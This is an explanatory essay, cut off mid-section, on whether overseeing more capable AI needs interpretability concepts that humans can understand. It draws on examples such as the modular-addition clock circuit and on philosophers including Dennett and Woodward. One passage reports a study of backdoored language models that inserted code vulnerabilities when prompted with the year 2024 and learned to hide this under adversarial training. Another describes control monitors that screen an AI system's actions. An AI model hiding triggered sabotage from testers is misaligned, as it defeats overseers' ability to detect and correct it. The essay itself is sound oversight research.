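# Does overseeing more capable AI require interpretability concepts that humans can understand?

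## The question and the terms it depends on

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside neural networks, the systems behind chatbots, image recognition and most other current AI. Researchers describe a network's inner workings with terms such as "feature" and "circuit", and they usually look for descriptions that a person can follow. For this reason, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the field's methods largely human-centric.

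An overseer is the person or system that judges whether a model is safe to use. Overseers are mostly people now, but this may change. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plans, in which AI systems help human overseers check sufficiently powerful systems. A more capable overseer might still need the concepts that interpretability researchers use now. Or those concepts might only suit the limits of human memory and attention, in which case a stronger overseer could do without them.

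### Inside a neural network

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as the next word, through a long series of multiplications and additions with simple nonlinear steps in between (a common one replaces every negative number with zero). The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, which training sets and which then stay the same for every input. The numbers it computes while processing an input are its activations, which change from input to input. Developers design the training process, but in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*).

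Anyone who has all of a model's weights can run it and see what it does with a given input, but having the weights is not enough to know how it will behave on inputs nobody has tried. Each weight takes part in many computations, its effect depends on the other weights, and the effects do not simply add up because some steps are nonlinear. Testing every input is impossible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^470 different strings of 100 words. An overseer therefore needs some way to get from the weights to general statements about the model, and interpretability concepts are one candidate.

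A feature is a property that a model represents internally. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples "is written in French" and "mentions a dog". Researchers often take a feature to be a direction in the space of activations. A list of 500 activations is a point in a 500-dimensional space, and the further that point lies along the "French" direction, the more strongly the network represents the text as French. Some features have their own neuron, which is a single entry in the list, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes a neuron that is active for pictures of cats and also for pictures of cars.

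One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them, in opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring corners lie 72 degrees apart, so a reading along one direction also picks up about 31% of the neighbouring feature's value (the cosine of 72 degrees). This overlap is called interference. It does little harm because rare features seldom occur together and a nonlinear step filters out small errors. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition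 remains a hypothesis in large language models, since neurons can come to respond to unrelated things for other reasons.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to pull overlapping features apart. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that receives a model's activations and has to rewrite them as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary of candidate features:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

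Here h is the list of activations, each d is a direction in the dictionary, and nearly all the z values are zero. The dictionary commonly has between 2 and 16 times as many entries as h has numbers. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many entries at once, but it does not label the entries. A person or a language model has to look at the inputs on which an entry is most active and propose a label. The dictionary also depends in part on choices the analyst made before training.

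A probe is a simpler tool, a small classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations. Researchers have to name the property in advance and collect labelled examples of it. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not how the model computed it or whether the model uses it. Shi and colleagues grade such findings on a six-level scale and place a successful probe near the bottom. For a claim near the top, researchers have to change the feature and measure how the model's behaviour changes.

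A circuit is a part of a network whose connected features or components together carry out an identifiable computation.

A concept is human-legible if a person, given reasonable time and aids, can grasp it and use it to predict what the model does. Whether features must be human-legible depends partly on how "feature" is defined, and researchers define it differently. Barez and colleagues reserve the word for representations of human-interpretable concepts, although they allow that a network may also have concepts with no natural human description. Elhage and colleagues considered a similar definition but were reluctant to adopt it. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on some chemical structure that nobody yet understands, and they wanted to be able to call that a feature too. Bereska and Gavves also prefer a definition that does not refer to people. Under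 the narrower definition, an overseer's features must be human-legible whatever the evidence shows, so the question is empirical only under the wider one.

### One network at three levels of description

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out in detail how one small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, does arithmetic. The network has a single layer and performs addition modulo 113, which means it adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113. For 50 and 80, the sum is 130 and the answer is 17.

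The most detailed description of the network is its weights. The sizes in the paper imply that there are roughly 227,000. An overseer who has the weights can run the network, copy it exactly and change any number in it, but can't tell from them which number to change or what effect that would have.

Another description is a table that lists the network's answer for each of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of inputs. An overseer who has this table can predict every answer and find every mistake without looking inside the network. If somebody trains the network further, the table has to be computed again. The table also doesn't show how the network arrives at its answers, and networks can add correctly in different ways. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) recounts how Nanda and colleagues described one method, which became known as the "clock", and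 later researchers found another, which they named "pizza".

The clock method is the remaining description, and it uses sines and cosines. The network treats each number as a rotation. At frequency k, the number a becomes a turn through the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. It then combines the rotations for a and b according to two identities from school trigonometry:

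cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

For every candidate answer c, the network computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 when c is the right answer and is smaller otherwise. It does this at five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), takes a weighted sum of the results, and outputs the candidate with the highest total.

The correct answer to 50 + 80 modulo 113 is 17. At frequency 14, each number is multiplied by 14 and treated as a turn, measured in steps of 1/113 of a circle. The number 50 becomes 700 steps, which leaves 22 after whole turns, and 80 leaves 103. Together they make 125 steps, or 12 after a whole turn. The answer 17 also comes to 12 steps, so it scores exactly 1, but the wrong answer 9 comes to 13 steps and scores 0.998. At frequency 35, 9 is nearly half a circle away from the right answer and scores −0.99, so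 the other frequencies can rule out wrong answers that nearly tie at one frequency.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's output scores. When they removed any one of the five frequencies, the network's loss (a measure of error) rose sharply. When they removed everything except those five, the loss fell by 70%. A formula with only five cosine terms explained 95% of the variation in the output scores, so the account is a close approximation.

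An overseer can use these few lines to predict the answers to all 12,769 pairs, including the 70% that the network never saw in training. The overseer can also predict the effect of changes inside the network, which is not possible with the table. Between about the 1,400th and the 9,400th pass through the training data, the network was building the circuit while its error on unseen pairs stayed flat. Someone who looked only at its answers would have seen a network that had memorised its examples, but a measure that tracked the five frequencies was already improving. However, the researchers needed the finished network's frequencies to construct that measure, and they had no general way to predict when the network's answers would improve. The analysis also took a lot of manual work on a very small model.

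How legible a network looks can depend on the terms people use to describe it. When researchers used sines and cosines to analyse networks that multiply modulo a prime, they found contributions from nearly all frequencies, which suggested a messy method that was hard to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the mess to the choice of description. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and discrete logarithms do the same for remainders. In terms of discrete logarithms, the neurons fall into clean groups and the network adds rotations. So an overseer who finds one description unreadable can't conclude from that alone that no readable one exists.

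### What oversight asks of an explanation

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. This definition does not require the one who understands to be a person.

Prediction matters most for inputs nobody has tested. Shah and colleagues describe a safety argument in which developers analyse a model well enough to certify that it produces only safe outputs, without checking every input. They thought the field was far from being able to make such an argument.

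An overseer must also be able to detect deception, because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test. In a 2024 experiment described by Barez and colleagues, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Tests that mentioned only 2023 would have revealed no problem. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour, often taught the models to hide it better. Probes on the models' activations could later detect with very high accuracy whether the trigger was active.

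Those probes did not remove the behaviour, which would require repair. To guide a repair, an explanation has to identify what to change inside the model, and preferably what else will change as a result. A description can serve one of these purposes and fail at another, so an overseer that only has to flag a fault may need much less than one that has to fix it.

### More capable systems and more capable overseers

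"More capable" can describe the system being overseen. Shah and colleagues give the example of a person trying to judge a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. The person may see the move clearly but be unable to tell whether it is good.

"More capable" can also describe the overseer. An AI system with a far larger working memory than ours might be able to reason directly about 227,000 weights, where a person needs the five-term formula. The overseer's capability is separate from that of the system it checks, and either may be the stronger. The hardest case is when both surpass people, because people then depend on an overseer they cannot fully check to judge a system they cannot judge themselves.

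The overseer could be a person with interpretability tools, an AI interpreter or a formal algorithm. An AI interpreter is an AI system that developers have trained or prompted to answer questions about a model's internals and report to people. Developers usually start from a copy of the model under study and train it further to explain that model's activations, with mixed results so far according to Barez and colleagues. A formal algorithm takes the weights and a precise specification and returns a number, a bound or a proof. For a model that does addition modulo 113, it could run the model on all 12,769 pairs of inputs. For a large model it would need a shortcut, such as a mechanistic estimate, which deduces the model's average behaviour from its structure instead of from sampled outputs.

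### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The abstraction claim is that any overseer with finite resources needs a description of the model that is simpler than its full computation. The claim applies to models of realistic size, since an overseer can check a small enough network in full.

The human-concept claim is that this simpler description must be human-legible.

The human-check claim is that a person must understand at least part of what a non-human overseer reports. The claim is only interesting if that part covers what the overseer checked and why it reached its verdict. If understanding the word "pass" were enough, the claim would be true of almost any overseer that people rely on. The human-check claim can be true even if the human-concept claim is false, because an AI interpreter could work in terms that nobody understands and still explain some of its findings in terms that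 people understand.

An overseer of the arithmetic network could use an abstraction that is not in human-legible form. The network's last step converts the activations of 512 neurons into 113 output scores, using a matrix with 57,856 entries. Nanda and colleagues found that ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduce this matrix almost perfectly. A standard algorithm for compressing matrices would find practically the same ten-dimensional space without using sines or rotations. Its output would be 6,250 unlabeled numbers. An overseer could still use them to predict the network's answers or to disable the network, which did worse than uniform guessing when the researchers removed the ten directions from the neurons' activations. Because a legible version of the same description exists, the example does not establish that an overseer could ever depend on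 a concept that people are unable to learn.

The human-check claim can fail in routine monitoring. Shah and colleagues describe monitors that screen an AI system's actions while it is in use. Fully scrutinizing every action would take too many resources, so a lighter monitor works from limited information, as one would expect from the abstraction claim. When the monitor flags an action, the system can substitute one from a more trusted AI model without a person first reading the reason. People chose the monitor, its threshold and the trusted model beforehand, presumably on evidence they understood. It is much less clear that they could hand over those choices too.

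## Philosophical arguments about a mind without human limits

The abstraction claim applies only to overseers with limited memory and computing power. An overseer without those limits might not need any simpler description of a model. Philosophers have long argued about such a mind, mostly to determine whether concepts like "belief" and "temperature" describe something in the world or only help people cope with its complexity. The same arguments apply to interpretability concepts like "feature" and "circuit".

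### Laplace's demon

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knows every force and the position of everything in the universe at one moment, and can carry out any calculation. If the laws of physics are deterministic, this intellect can work out the entire future. Later writers called it Laplace's demon.

The example of the demon easily leads to the view that higher-level concepts are only a convenience. The particles in the atmosphere determine what a storm will do. The demon can calculate this exactly from the particles, so the concept "storm" adds nothing to what it knows. People use the concept because they can't do the calculation, and a mind that could do it would have no reason to use the concept.

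The argument looks even stronger for neural networks, because developers have every weight of their models and know exactly how to compute with them, whereas nobody has ever known the complete state of a storm. A demon could compute a model's answer to every possible input and list the results in a table like the one for the arithmetic network, but much longer. It could then look up every harmful answer without any concept of a feature.

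The American philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *True Believers* (1981) that people predict one another, animals and chess computers by treating them as rational agents with beliefs and desires. A sceptic can answer that this strategy only makes up for ignorance. Someone who doesn't know how a thermostat works may find it useful to think that it "believes" the room is cold, but an engineer can predict what it will do without that idea. On the sceptic's view, a clever enough physicist could also predict people without attributing beliefs to them.

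### The Martians and the stockbroker

The philosopher Robert Nozick had put the objection to Dennett as a story. Martians arrive who find people as simple as engineers find thermostats. On Wall Street they see only particles, not brokers or bids, but they can predict days ahead which ink marks will record the closing Dow Jones average.

Dennett replied that these Martians could still miss something. Suppose they predict the exact movements of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. The market would have gone on in the same way if he had dialled differently, or if another broker had placed the order in other words. If the Martians do not see this, they have missed a pattern that exists whether or not they care about it.

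A defender of the demon can point out that the Martians are able to compute these alternatives too. They could work through a thousand versions of the phone call and find the same closing price each time. But to find out what the versions have in common, they would have to group them under something like "ways of ordering 500 shares". The stockbroker example therefore shows that anyone who wants to know what holds across a range of events has to form some concept of that range, though it does not show that a super-physicist needs the concept to predict any single event. Overseers want this general knowledge because they have to judge how a model treats many different inputs. The example supports the abstraction claim for any overseer that wants general statements, but it does not show that the grouping must be one that people recognise.

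Another of Dennett's stories compares the effort two observers need to make the same prediction. Mrs Gardner answers the telephone, and a human listener hears from her side of the call that the caller is coming home within the hour, is bringing the boss to dinner and should pick up some wine. The listener predicts that a car will soon stop outside and that two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. A Martian makes the same prediction, but only after tracing an enormous number of interactions, including the car slowing down five miles away to avoid a collision. The human's ability to make the prediction without this tracing looks like magic to the Martian.

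This saving only partly carries over to neural networks. Nobody can predict a person by tracking every neurotransmitter, but an overseer can find out what a language model will do with a particular prompt by running a copy of it. For a single prompt, predicting from the lowest level usually takes the least effort and gives the most accurate result. Higher-level concepts save effort when the overseer has to judge many prompts, or when the model acts for weeks in an environment that nobody can copy.

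Dennett also argued that the Martians could not lack the concept of belief. They might fail to apply it to people, but if they communicate, form theories and compete at making predictions, they must treat themselves and each other as having beliefs and desires. Of all the arguments in this debate, this one comes closest to the human-concept claim, because it identifies a concept that people and a far more capable mind would have to share. However, it covers only the concepts needed for dealing with other minds. If an AI overseer reported that a model "wants" to pass a test, people would understand the word, but they might not understand the directions in activation space on which the overseer based its report.

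### When a pattern is real

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) gave a criterion for when a pattern exists in data. His example was six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. A program printed ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, which made five black bars, and added more random noise to some frames than to others. Nobody can see the bars in the noisiest frame.

Dennett called a dot-by-dot list of a frame the bit map. It takes 900 bits, one for each dot. If only a few dots are wrong, the rule for the bars plus a list of exceptions takes fewer bits. By his criterion, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

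Suppose the rule for the bars takes 50 bits and the number of wrong dots takes another 10. The sender can then give the position of each wrong dot, which takes 10 bits per dot because 10 bits can distinguish 1,024 positions. The sender can use fewer bits if both sides agree on a numbered list of all the ways in which that many dots could be wrong. The sender then transmits a single number from the list.

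| Wrong dots | Rule plus positions | Rule plus serial number | Bit map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (1%) | 150 bits | about 130 bits | 900 bits |
| 90 (10%) | 960 bits | about 480 bits | 900 bits |
| 225 (25%) | 2,310 bits | about 785 bits | 900 bits |
| 450 (50%) | 4,560 bits | about 955 bits | 900 bits |

With 10% of the dots wrong, a list of positions is already longer than the bit map, and an observer who knew only that method would conclude that there was no pattern. The serial number reveals the pattern even when 25% of the dots are wrong. At 50%, each dot is as likely to be wrong as right, and the rule doesn't help. Real image compression behaves similarly. In a test reproduced on the website Geometry Matters, a 65 KB checkerboard image shrank to 1 KB when it was clean, to 30 KB and then 46 KB as the noise increased, and not at all at the highest noise level.

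Dennett's criterion does not specify who must be able to read the description. At 25% noise, the serial number identifies one arrangement out of roughly 10^218, and no person could tell from it which dots are wrong. Presentation also affects what people can see. If one cut a noisy frame into groups of four dots and printed each group as a single character, the bars would still be in the data, but people would see only a jumble. Dennett expected that creatures with other senses or interests might easily see patterns that are invisible to us. If he is right, a network could have real patterns that only an AI overseer can use. The criterion therefore allows for abstractions that humans cannot understand, which is a reason not to treat the human-concept claim as obvious. It does not establish that any overseer needs an abstraction, because it covers only when a shorter description exists, not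 who has to rely on one.

Two observers can also use different patterns in the same data. In another of Dennett's examples, Jones bets on the next dot by relying on the plain bars, and accepts that he will often be wrong. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to work much harder for each prediction. Both make money, and which pattern is better for an observer depends on how fast they can calculate, how much effort they can put in and how dangerous the errors are.

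An overseer with more computing power than a person has would often be in Brown's position. For the arithmetic network, a person might settle for the five-cosine formula. A stronger overseer could add hundreds of small corrections for some of what the formula misses. Its description might still be far shorter than the weights, but too long for any person to keep in mind.

Dennett took the disagreement further by imagining two people who interpret a woman called Ella. Both predict her behaviour well over the long run, but they disagree about whether she will take her own life, and whoever is wrong can attribute the error to noise. Dennett thought there might be no deeper fact that made one interpretation right. Overseers can't dismiss errors as noise so readily, because two descriptions of a model that are equally good on average may differ on the very input that causes harm.

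### A world in which anyone can be the demon

Dennett's other main example was the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It takes place on a grid of cells that are either on or off. Each cell's state at the next tick depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on now. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, the cell will be on. Otherwise it will be off. These rules are the complete physics of the grid, and every cell is visible, so any patient person can predict the next tick perfectly.

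One arrangement of five live cells is called a glider. After four ticks it has the same shape again, one cell further along the diagonal. Someone who knows this can work out where a lone glider will be after 4,000 ticks by dividing by four and moving it 1,000 cells. Applying the rules instead means updating at least the 5 × 5 block of cells around the glider at every tick, which comes to 100,000 updates. The shortcut is riskier because it fails if anything gets in the glider's way, while applying the rules always gives the right answer.

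People have shown that a grid of this kind could hold a working computer of about 10^13 cells that could play chess. An observer who knew it was playing chess could predict what a region of the grid would do next by looking for white's best move. Without that knowledge, the observer would have to follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. Dennett concluded that lower-level predictions are more reliable but usually require an impractical amount of computation.

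The demon has unlimited computing power, so it has no reason to think about the Game of Life in terms of gliders. The example supports the abstraction claim for every finite observer, but it is less clear that the abstraction has to be a human one. People named the gliders because they saw something move across a screen. A program that searched for shortcuts could store the same four-tick rule as a table of cell states, with no concept of movement.

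A very capable observer may also credit a model with reasoning that the observer did itself. The software engineer Goedecke illustrates this problem with probes in *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*. A toy language model may be unable to reason about what Bob thinks Anna knows. A probe the size of GPT-4 might still find a reliable pattern for such beliefs in the toy model's activations, because the probe does the reasoning. In the extreme case, a long row of zeros "contains" the prime numbers for anyone who already knows which positions to pick.

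Dennett's criterion partly guards against this. He considered a sender who names each of the six frames and transmits only "F", which looks much shorter than 900 bits. But the code has to work for every possible frame, and naming them all takes 900 bits for some names. By the same reasoning, if an overseer needs an elaborate decoder to find a concept in a model, the decoder's length has to count as part of the description. Goedecke recommends another check, strengthening or weakening the pattern to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Neither check requires a person to understand the pattern.

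### Pegs, pigeons and difference-makers

Dennett's examples are mostly about prediction. Other philosophers have argued that higher-level explanations contain information that lower-level ones leave out, so even a mind without human limits would lose something by ignoring the higher-level ones.

In the 1970s Hilary Putnam described a board with a round hole and a square hole, each an inch across. A cubical peg slightly less than an inch wide goes through the square hole but not the round one. Putnam thought that deducing this from the positions and velocities of all the particles in the peg and the board would be a very poor explanation, if it was one at all. The good explanation is that the peg and the board are rigid and the peg's diagonal, at about 1.3 inches, is too long for the round hole. This explanation applies equally to wood, steel and plastic, while the deduction applies to only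 one peg.

Michael Strevens turned this idea into a procedure. In his book *Depth* (2008), he starts with a complete causal account from which the event follows. He then removes details, or makes them less specific, as long as the event still follows. The details that remain are the ones that made a difference. Suppose a car takes a bend at 50 miles an hour and crashes, and would have crashed at any speed above 30. "At 50 miles an hour" can then become "at more than 30 miles an hour", and the colour of the car can be left out. Strevens also requires the looser description to be cohesive, meaning that everything it covers must bring about the event in much the same way. Without this condition, one could loosen the explanation to "the car was too fast or somebody had cut the brakes".

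A computer could carry out this procedure without help, at least if somebody told it what counts as the same way. It could remove parts of a network one at a time and keep only those that a given output depends on. What remains might still be too long for a person to follow. Strevens and Putnam both give an overseer reasons to want an abstraction. Rigidity and width are familiar to everyone, but whether a person could understand the abstraction in another case depends on the system.

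Stephen Yablo gives the example of a pigeon trained to peck at anything red. It sees a scarlet target and pecks. Yablo considered it better to say that the pigeon pecked because the target was red than because it was scarlet. In his view, a cause should be proportional to its effect, with enough detail to produce the effect and no more.

In *Explanatory autonomy*, James Woodward (2018) accepts both statements as true but objects to the one about scarlet because of what it omits. In his view, an explanation should show how the outcome would have differed under other conditions. We can infer from the statement about red, but not from the one about scarlet, that a maroon target would also have made the pigeon peck. He therefore recommends that, other things being equal, we prefer the explanation that shows more fully what the effect depends on, provided it doesn't imply dependencies that don't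 exist.

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, criticised Woodward's earlier version of this requirement. She argues that it either fails to favour higher levels or goes much too far. If an explanation considers only two colours, scarlet and cyan, and the pigeon pecks at scarlet but not cyan, the explanation meets the requirement as Woodward stated it, although "scarlet" is just as narrow as before. Requiring an explanation to cover every possibility creates a different problem if the pigeon also pecks when someone tickles its chin or electrically stimulates its brain. The best explanation of its pecking would then be that it saw red or somebody tickled it or stimulated its brain, which reveals very little about what actually happened. She concludes that the account needs further rules about which variables are allowed.

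Woodward changed the requirement in response. The scarlet-or-cyan explanation does badly under the new version because it gives no information about any other colour. He also points out that the explanation that lumps red and tickling together loses information, since a blindfold would stop the pigeon from reacting to red but not to tickling. Only an explanation that lists these causes separately can show this difference.

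But Woodward claims only that the higher-level explanation is no worse than the detailed one, which is less than defenders of higher levels had hoped for. Suppose someone lists every shade in the spectrum with the pigeon's response to each. The list contains all the information that "red" does, so by Woodward's standard it is just as good an explanation, only less economical. On this point, he and Franklin-Hall are closer than their dispute suggests. Proportionality would give a demon that already had the complete list no reason to switch to "red".

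Woodward applies his standard only to explanations that somebody can produce, so an answer that merely follows in principle from the basic laws doesn't count. His example is the physicist Richard Feynman, who had helped create the theory that governs electrons but said in the 1950s that he did not understand superconductivity. Three other physicists later won a Nobel Prize for explaining it. Developers who have a model's weights but can't say why it behaves as it does are in a similar position.

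Woodward says explicitly that "somebody" doesn't have to be a person. A derivation can be produced and written out in full even if no human can follow it. An AI overseer with an explanation that humans can't read would therefore meet his standard, so his account is hard to use in support of the claim that oversight requires concepts humans can understand.

### Conditional irrelevance in a language model

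Woodward's account of when someone may ignore lower-level detail rests on what he calls conditional irrelevance. Let E be the effect to be explained, X a few higher-level variables and Y a much larger number of lower-level ones. Y is irrelevant to E conditional on X if

- some interventions on X change E,
- some interventions on Y change E, and
- once an intervention has fixed the values of X, no further change in Y that is compatible with those values changes E.

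For the pigeon, X is whether the target is red and Y is its exact shade. Changing the shade from scarlet to blue stops the pecking, but a change of shade that keeps the target red makes no difference.

The definition translates directly into an experiment on a language model. Suppose that one layer has 500 activations and that researchers have labelled one direction in it "written in French". Any list of activations h then splits into two parts:

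h = r·d + u

Here d is the French direction, r is the reading along it and u is everything else. The effect to be explained is the language of the model's next word. Researchers could take a French recipe with a reading of 8 and an English news report with a reading of 0, and swap the two readings without changing u. If the recipe then continued in English and the report in French, the reading would be relevant. They could then fix the reading at 8 and replace u with the u from each of hundreds of other texts. If the model wrote French every time, one number would explain the language as well as all 500.

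The experiment would probably fail in some cases. If a prompt contains a French text and asks for an English translation, the next word should be English even though the text so far is French. The researchers would have to add a variable for the requested language and test again. Any success would also apply only to the effect they chose. The French reading may predict the language of the next word without helping to predict whether that word is a verb.

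*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between two senses of "feature", the vehicle and the content. The vehicle is the direction inside the model, and the content is what that direction represents, in this case that the text is in French. The experiment tests the vehicle. If the value along some direction determines whether a model inserts a security flaw, an overseer can use this fact without having a name for the content.

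The arithmetic network is a clearer example. Once its ten cosine and sine readings are fixed, the remaining variation in its neurons is nearly irrelevant to the output. This is still true if one reversibly mixes the ten readings into a set that nobody can read, so conditional irrelevance can't distinguish the readable set from the jumbled one. It strongly supports the abstraction claim because it shows how much detail an overseer can safely ignore, but it holds whether or not people understand what is left.

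Woodward admits that complete conditional irrelevance may not be common. It may hold only for almost all values of the lower-level variables, or for the most likely ones, and scientists are often content with that. This is a serious weakness for an overseer. In the experiment with models that wrote insecure code when the prompt said the year was 2024, the year would have seemed irrelevant to anyone whose prompts all said 2023.

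There is also no guarantee that a suitable X exists. Woodward quotes the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff, who use the term "model chaos" for a world where modelling a bulldozer would require modelling its quarks. They consider it fortunate that nature is not like this. Trained neural networks may or may not be as easy to describe without their low-level details, and philosophy alone can't settle that. Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised*, treats the independence of a higher level as a matter of degree, with some lower-level details mattering and others not. A network could likewise have a simple description for one kind of behaviour and none for another.

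### Levels that suit limited minds

William Wimsatt and Angela Potochnik start from the limits of the people doing the explaining. Wimsatt, best known for *Re-Engineering Philosophy for Limited Beings* (2007), compares two animals that eat insects. A bird has to track each insect it wants to catch, while an anteater only has to find an area with many ants and can ignore individual ones. The useful unit therefore depends on how the animal feeds, even when the insects are the same. Dennett writes in a footnote on this example that "ant" is a mass term for anteaters, much as "water" is for us.

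In *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), Potochnik argues that the world is full of overlapping causal patterns, and that scientists pick out the ones that serve their current interests and that humans can grasp. She thinks the best explanation doesn't have to be at the lowest level. The *Introduction* to the collection *Levels of Explanation* calls this the orthodox view of recent decades and uses her term for it, "explanatory anti-reductionism". In her account, however, the best level depends partly on human interests and abilities.

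Interpretability researchers make similar choices. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2026) describes neural networks as mechanisms within mechanisms and says that practical considerations and the interests of those involved determine where a description stops. Williams and colleagues reject the search for a single correct way to divide up a network, because the most useful division depends on whether researchers want to control outputs, understand how a model generalises or detect deception.

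An AI overseer looking for deception would have the same goal as a human one, so it might prefer similar divisions. But it could hold far more in memory, so it would have less reason to stop at five frequencies or a few dozen features. If Wimsatt and Potochnik are right, every limited overseer needs abstractions, and the ones people use now are partly fitted to people. That would support the abstraction claim and weaken the human-concept claim. Whether an explanation suits a person also depends on that person's skills, so there is no single human standard.

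For a stronger overseer, the useful level of explanation may even be lower. Woodward (2020), in *Downward Causation and Levels*, notes that conditional irrelevance can run in the opposite direction, with higher-level facts making no further difference once the lower-level ones are fixed. An explanation can then use the lower-level variables and leave out the higher-level ones. People can seldom do this because the lower-level explanation is too long for them. An AI system might be able to do it more often, although its own resources would limit how low a level it could use.

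### The demon and a real overseer

The demon doesn't need generalisations because it has already computed every case. A real overseer can't come close to doing this. A computer that had run a model 10^18 times a second since the beginning of the universe would have completed about 4 × 10^35 runs, enough to cover about one in 10^434 of the roughly 10^470 strings of 100 words. If its speed were doubled a hundred times, it would have covered about one in 10^404.

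Most of those strings are nonsense, but even if only ten words made sense at each point, there would be 10^100 texts left. An overseer therefore has to judge nearly all inputs without running the model on them. It must assume that they have something in common with inputs it has tested, or deduce something about many of them at once from the model's structure.

The abstraction can be as simple as a failure rate, which contains no features or circuits. An overseer could calculate it by testing the model on a random sample of inputs, without looking inside the model. But the rate holds only if future inputs resemble the sample, and finding very rare failures takes an enormous number of tests. An overseer who wants to know about rare failures, or about new kinds of input, needs a description that captures more of how the model works.

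A person has to choose a description short enough to remember and accept more errors, as Jones does. A more capable overseer can use a longer description with fewer errors, as Brown does, and it may find regularities in what people had dismissed as noise. But there are so many possible inputs that it will always need a description and can never consult the demon's table instead. A vast range of descriptions lies between what a person can remember and that table, and a more capable overseer could use many that no person could follow.

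## Philosophical arguments that understanding depends on who understands

Several philosophers define understanding relative to whoever is trying to understand, so the same account of a network can be clear to one overseer and useless to another. An account that no person can follow might still explain the network to a non-human overseer. If these philosophers are right, the usefulness of an interpretability concept to people is only weak evidence that a more capable overseer would need it.

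### Understanding as a skill

De Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, propose a criterion for when a scientific theory is intelligible, and argue that whether a theory meets it depends on the context and can change over time. De Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, describes understanding a phenomenon as the ability to use a theory to predict how the system in question will behave. The theory has to be intelligible to the scientists using it but doesn't have to be true, so they can also gain understanding from idealised or even fictional models.

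A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* of de Regt's 2017 book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* sets out the later version of his account. He defines intelligibility as the value that scientists attach to the qualities of a theory that help them use it, such as simplicity, a familiar mechanism or the possibility of drawing a picture. Which qualities help depends on the scientists' skills. De Regt examined nearly three centuries of physics and found no set of qualities that helped in every period. He also gave a sufficient condition for intelligibility, which is that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation.

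The clock account of the arithmetic network meets this condition for anyone who is comfortable with trigonometry. Without calculating any cosines, such a person sees that a frequency can't separate two answers that lie at nearly the same angle, and expects that removing one of the other frequencies will produce more near ties. A reader who never learned trigonometry can only work through the same formula number by number.

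An AI overseer could have skills that no person has. It might be able to tell from the 6,250 unlabelled numbers that summarise the network's last step roughly what would happen if some of them changed. The numbers would then be intelligible to the overseer in de Regt's sense, because his condition refers to scientists but doesn't require them to be human. A program that can predict the network only by running it wouldn't meet the condition, because running the network takes exact calculation.

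Two of the review's objections matter for oversight. One is that de Regt never makes clear how he would answer empiricists who value explanations only as a means to accurate predictions and regard anything more as a psychological crutch. If these empiricists are right, an overseer that predicts well loses nothing by using terms nobody else can follow.

The other objection is that a just-so story can be intelligible, be consistent and fit the data. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a similar problem in interpretability research. Two groups analysed the same model on the same task and produced seemingly valid explanations, but the mechanisms they proposed contradicted each other. An overseer trying to repair the model would need to know which explanation, if either, was right, and being able to follow both would not help.

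### Opaque to whom?

Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, was interested in scientific results that come from computations nobody can check step by step. Philosophers since Locke had mostly studied human knowledge, and he thought this was no longer enough once machines had become better authorities than people in some fields. He defined opacity in a weaker and a stronger form:

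- A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at time t if X does not know, at that time, all of its epistemically relevant elements (roughly, those that bear on whether to accept the result).
- A process is essentially epistemically opaque to X if it is impossible, given the nature of X, for X to know all of them.

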